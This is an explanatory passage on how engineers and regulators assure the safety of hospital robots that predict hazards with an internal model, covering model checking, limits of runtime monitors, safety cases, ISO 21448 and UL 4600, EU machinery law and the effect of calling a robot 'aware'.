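The engine's rules are the easiest part to check, because the same inputs and settings always produce the same list of actions. A technique called *model checking* searches every possible state of such a program for one that violates a requirement. Winfield's example of the person walking towards the hole has four actions, each with two whole-number danger scores from 0 to 10. A computer can check all $11^8$, or about 214 million, combinations of scores.

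Such a check would find that Winfield's rule can leave the evaluator with no actions to offer. This happens when every action endangers the robot and all of them are equally safe for the person, because the rule then allows only actions that are safe for the robot. Winfield knew the list could be empty and suggested offering the least unsafe actions instead, but the rule as he wrote it doesn't do so in this case.

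A correct rule can still produce a bad decision from bad inputs. Winfield lists three causes: the robot perceives its surroundings wrongly, the simulator is not accurate enough, or the simulation stops before it reaches the hazard. Engineers can reduce all three by testing, but they can't prove that a camera will detect every patient or that a simulated floor has the same grip as the real one. Winfield argues that perception errors don't count against his approach, because no robot or animal perceives perfectly. This is fair when comparing two robots with the same camera, but a hospital deciding whether to buy either of them needs to know how often the camera fails.

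Engineers also cannot prove how people will behave. They can prove that a robot will stop in time if nobody approaches it faster than 1.6 metres per second, but they cannot prove that everyone will stay below that speed, since someone might run.

Some limits remain even if the software has no faults. Suppose an empty corridor and a child behind a trolley look nearly the same to the robot, but it is safe to drive on at full speed only in the first case. Let $\delta$ measure how different the robot's information is in the two cases, from 0 (identical) to 1 (always distinguishable). Wan and colleagues prove that

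$$\alpha + \beta + \delta \ge 1,$$

where $\alpha$ is the largest risk of approving an unsafe action and $\beta$ is how often the monitor may withhold approval when driving on would be safe. If the two cases look identical and the hospital wants the robot to keep going in 90 per cent of the safe ones, $\beta$ is 0.1 and $\alpha$ is at least 0.9. The monitor would then approve driving on in at least nine out of ten cases with a child behind the trolley. A better internal model can't change this unless it gets more information. The hospital could add a ceiling camera that sees behind the trolley, or have the robot go slowly enough to be safe in both cases.

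*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) reports that realistic systems with learned components still cannot be completely verified. For the risk that remains after testing and proofs, it recommends runtime assurance, which aims to restrict what the learned controller may do without having to verify the controller itself.

### Making the case for a particular robot

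Because no single proof or test is enough, engineers combine them in a *safety case*, a written argument that a system is safe enough for a given use, with evidence for each step. For the hospital robot, the main claim might be that it will injure fewer than one person in a million encounters. Smaller claims support it, such as that the robot detects people lying on the floor, that its brakes stop it within 75 centimetres, and that technicians will notice if the brakes wear out. An assessor then looks for gaps in the argument, such as what happens on a wet floor.

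One useful model is ISO 21448, a standard for self-driving vehicles published in 2022. It covers harm that occurs when nothing has broken but the design is inadequate or people misuse the vehicle in foreseeable ways. Uber's test car in Tempe is an example, because its software discarded the woman's earlier positions as programmed. Developers following the standard make known hazardous situations safe enough and search for unknown ones until the remaining risk is acceptable.

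UL 4600, first published in 2020, requires a safety case for the whole autonomous product. Philip Koopman, who later analysed the Cruise accident, led its development. The standard lists topics that the safety case must address but doesn't prescribe a design or a pass mark for road tests. It also requires independent assessment, and developers must keep tracking safety indicators after the product enters service to catch false assumptions.

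An internal model can make a safety case easier by removing the need to list every hazard, but harder by requiring evidence about the knowledge the robot uses to judge risk. In *Action Planning for Autonomous Systems with respect to Safety Aspects*, Ertle, Gamrad and colleagues share Winfield's premise that designers can't list every hazard, and add that if they could, the robot would hardly need autonomy. Their robot predicts future situations, checks them against general principles, such as keeping plastic away from heat, and avoids plans with too high a risk. If it finds no unacceptable risk within the next five actions, any five permitted actions should leave it safe, provided its model is right and its principles cover the hazard. Ertle and colleagues recognise that making this safety knowledge complete is a key problem.

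### Could an awareness profile count as evidence?

Each result in the corridor robot's awareness profile could support one of the smaller claims in a safety case. But the main claim is about injuries, which the profile doesn't measure.

To connect the two, the hospital needs to know what happens after the robot misses somebody. The expected number of injuries is

$$\text{encounters} \times P(\text{miss}) \times P(\text{contact} \mid \text{miss}) \times P(\text{injury} \mid \text{contact}).$$

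The robot encounters people 400 times a day, or 146,000 times a year. The test with 200 mannequins ruled out only miss rates above 1.5 per cent, so the robot could miss up to 2,190 people a year. If people step aside or the bumper stops the robot in 99 per cent of these cases, up to about 22 contacts remain. If one contact in 20 causes an injury, the hospital should expect up to about one injury a year.

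The profile gives only the miss rate. The 99 per cent and the one in 20 are guesses, and a hospital would have to estimate them from near misses, minor bumps and tests of contact force. These figures may also change with the robot's other abilities. For instance, a robot that misses people mostly at blind corners gives them less time to step aside.

Counting injuries directly would avoid these guesses but would take too long. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a robot injures fewer than one person in a million encounters, the hospital would need about three million encounters without an injury, which would take one robot 20 years. The profile is useful because it gives results before the robot enters service. The hospital can then use near misses to check within months whether those results predict anything.

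### What European law requires

*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. It covers machines in general, which would normally include a meal-delivery robot. It excludes cars approved under the EU's vehicle rules and machines built for temporary use in research laboratories.

Under the regulation, manufacturers must first design hazards out, then add protection against those that remain, and finally warn users about any that are still left. Limiting a robot's speed and giving it soft padding therefore come before adding an engine that predicts collisions, because the engine is a protective measure.

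The strictest checks apply to safety functions that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". According to the European Parliament's summary, a third party must assess these functions, whether the manufacturer sells them separately or builds them into a machine. The law firm Gowling WLG, in *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026), interprets this as covering any machine that uses machine learning for safety. The wording seems narrower, since a person detector that engineers train once and then freeze does not obviously evolve. The regulation's list of definitions doesn't define "self-evolving".

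Winfield's engine, with its fixed rules and hand-written simulator, would probably escape this requirement. He suggests that adding learning wouldn't compromise its safety, but the law takes a more cautious view. If a machine's behaviour can evolve, the European Union requires its manufacturer to:

- keep it within its defined task and movement space
- assess hazards that could arise from the way its behaviour is intended to evolve
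- prevent it from changing its own settings or rules, even while learning, where this could create a hazard
- record data about its safety decisions and keep them for a year
- make it possible to correct the machine at all times.

These rules cover the machine's limits and records, and the manufacturer can use either an internal model or a fence. Interempresas' *Reglamento de Máquinas y Reglamento de Ciberresiliencia, leídos desde la planta* adds that machines sold from January 2027 must identify the software they need to run safely and collect evidence of every intervention in it, including authorised ones. This would help an investigator find out whether an update had changed the robot's behaviour before an accident.

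In July 2026 the European Union changed its AI Act so that most of the act's requirements for high-risk AI no longer apply directly to machines. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. According to EUROGIP, a manufacturer should in principle no longer need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* objects that this leaves a two-year gap without AI-specific rules on matters such as data quality. Its hypothetical example is a forklift whose emergency brake fails to recognise a worker, with no record to explain why. The gap is real, but much of it exists because the same law delays the AI Act's requirements for such products until August 2028. The Machinery Regulation's recording duty only partly answers the objection, because it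 covers only self-evolving systems. Manufacturers also keep the data solely to prove compliance to a national authority, so a safety representative has no right to them under this rule.

### Delay, new faults and the word "aware"

An internal model takes time to run. If the hospital robot updates its forecasts twice a second, it can travel 75 centimetres between updates, and it needs another 75 centimetres to stop. It would then need 1.5 metres of clear floor, twice as much as a robot that brakes immediately. Winfield suggests running the simulation only when something nearby starts to move, and slowing the robot while the simulation runs. He also proposes adjusting the level of detail to the hazard, because a detailed simulator may be too slow and a crude one may predict wrongly. A reactive brake that stays active throughout would remove most of the danger from the delay.

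The model also introduces new faults. For example, a technician might update the robot's controller but forget the copy inside the simulator, which would then predict the old version's behaviour. Jäger and colleagues note that safety filters can cause *chattering*, rapid switching between commands. A robot that repeatedly starts and stops beside a patient with a walking frame might startle her into falling without touching her.

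Describing a product as "aware" could change how people behave near it. Studies of driver-assistance systems give some idea of how names affect people. *What's in a name?* (2020), by Eric Teoh of the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, reports a survey of about 2,000 drivers on five such systems, all of which need the driver to keep watching the road. For the name "Autopilot", 48 per cent thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with no more than 33 per cent for each of the other four names. In another study that year, the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety introduced the same system to one group as "AutonoDrive", stressing what it could do, and to another as "DriveAssist", stressing its limits. The first group was more likely to overestimate the system, but the study can't separate the effect of the name from that of the introduction.

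These studies are about drivers' beliefs, and neither tested the word "aware" or how people behave when walking past a robot. But even a modest effect could matter. If shared tracking errors mean the engine only cuts the risk from 2 to 1.2 per cent, people would cancel that benefit by stepping in front of the robot about 1.6 times as often. A hospital could test this by putting different signs on identical robots and measuring how closely people cut in front of them. Until it has the results, a sign saying "This robot cannot see round corners" would be safer than one saying "This robot is aware of you".
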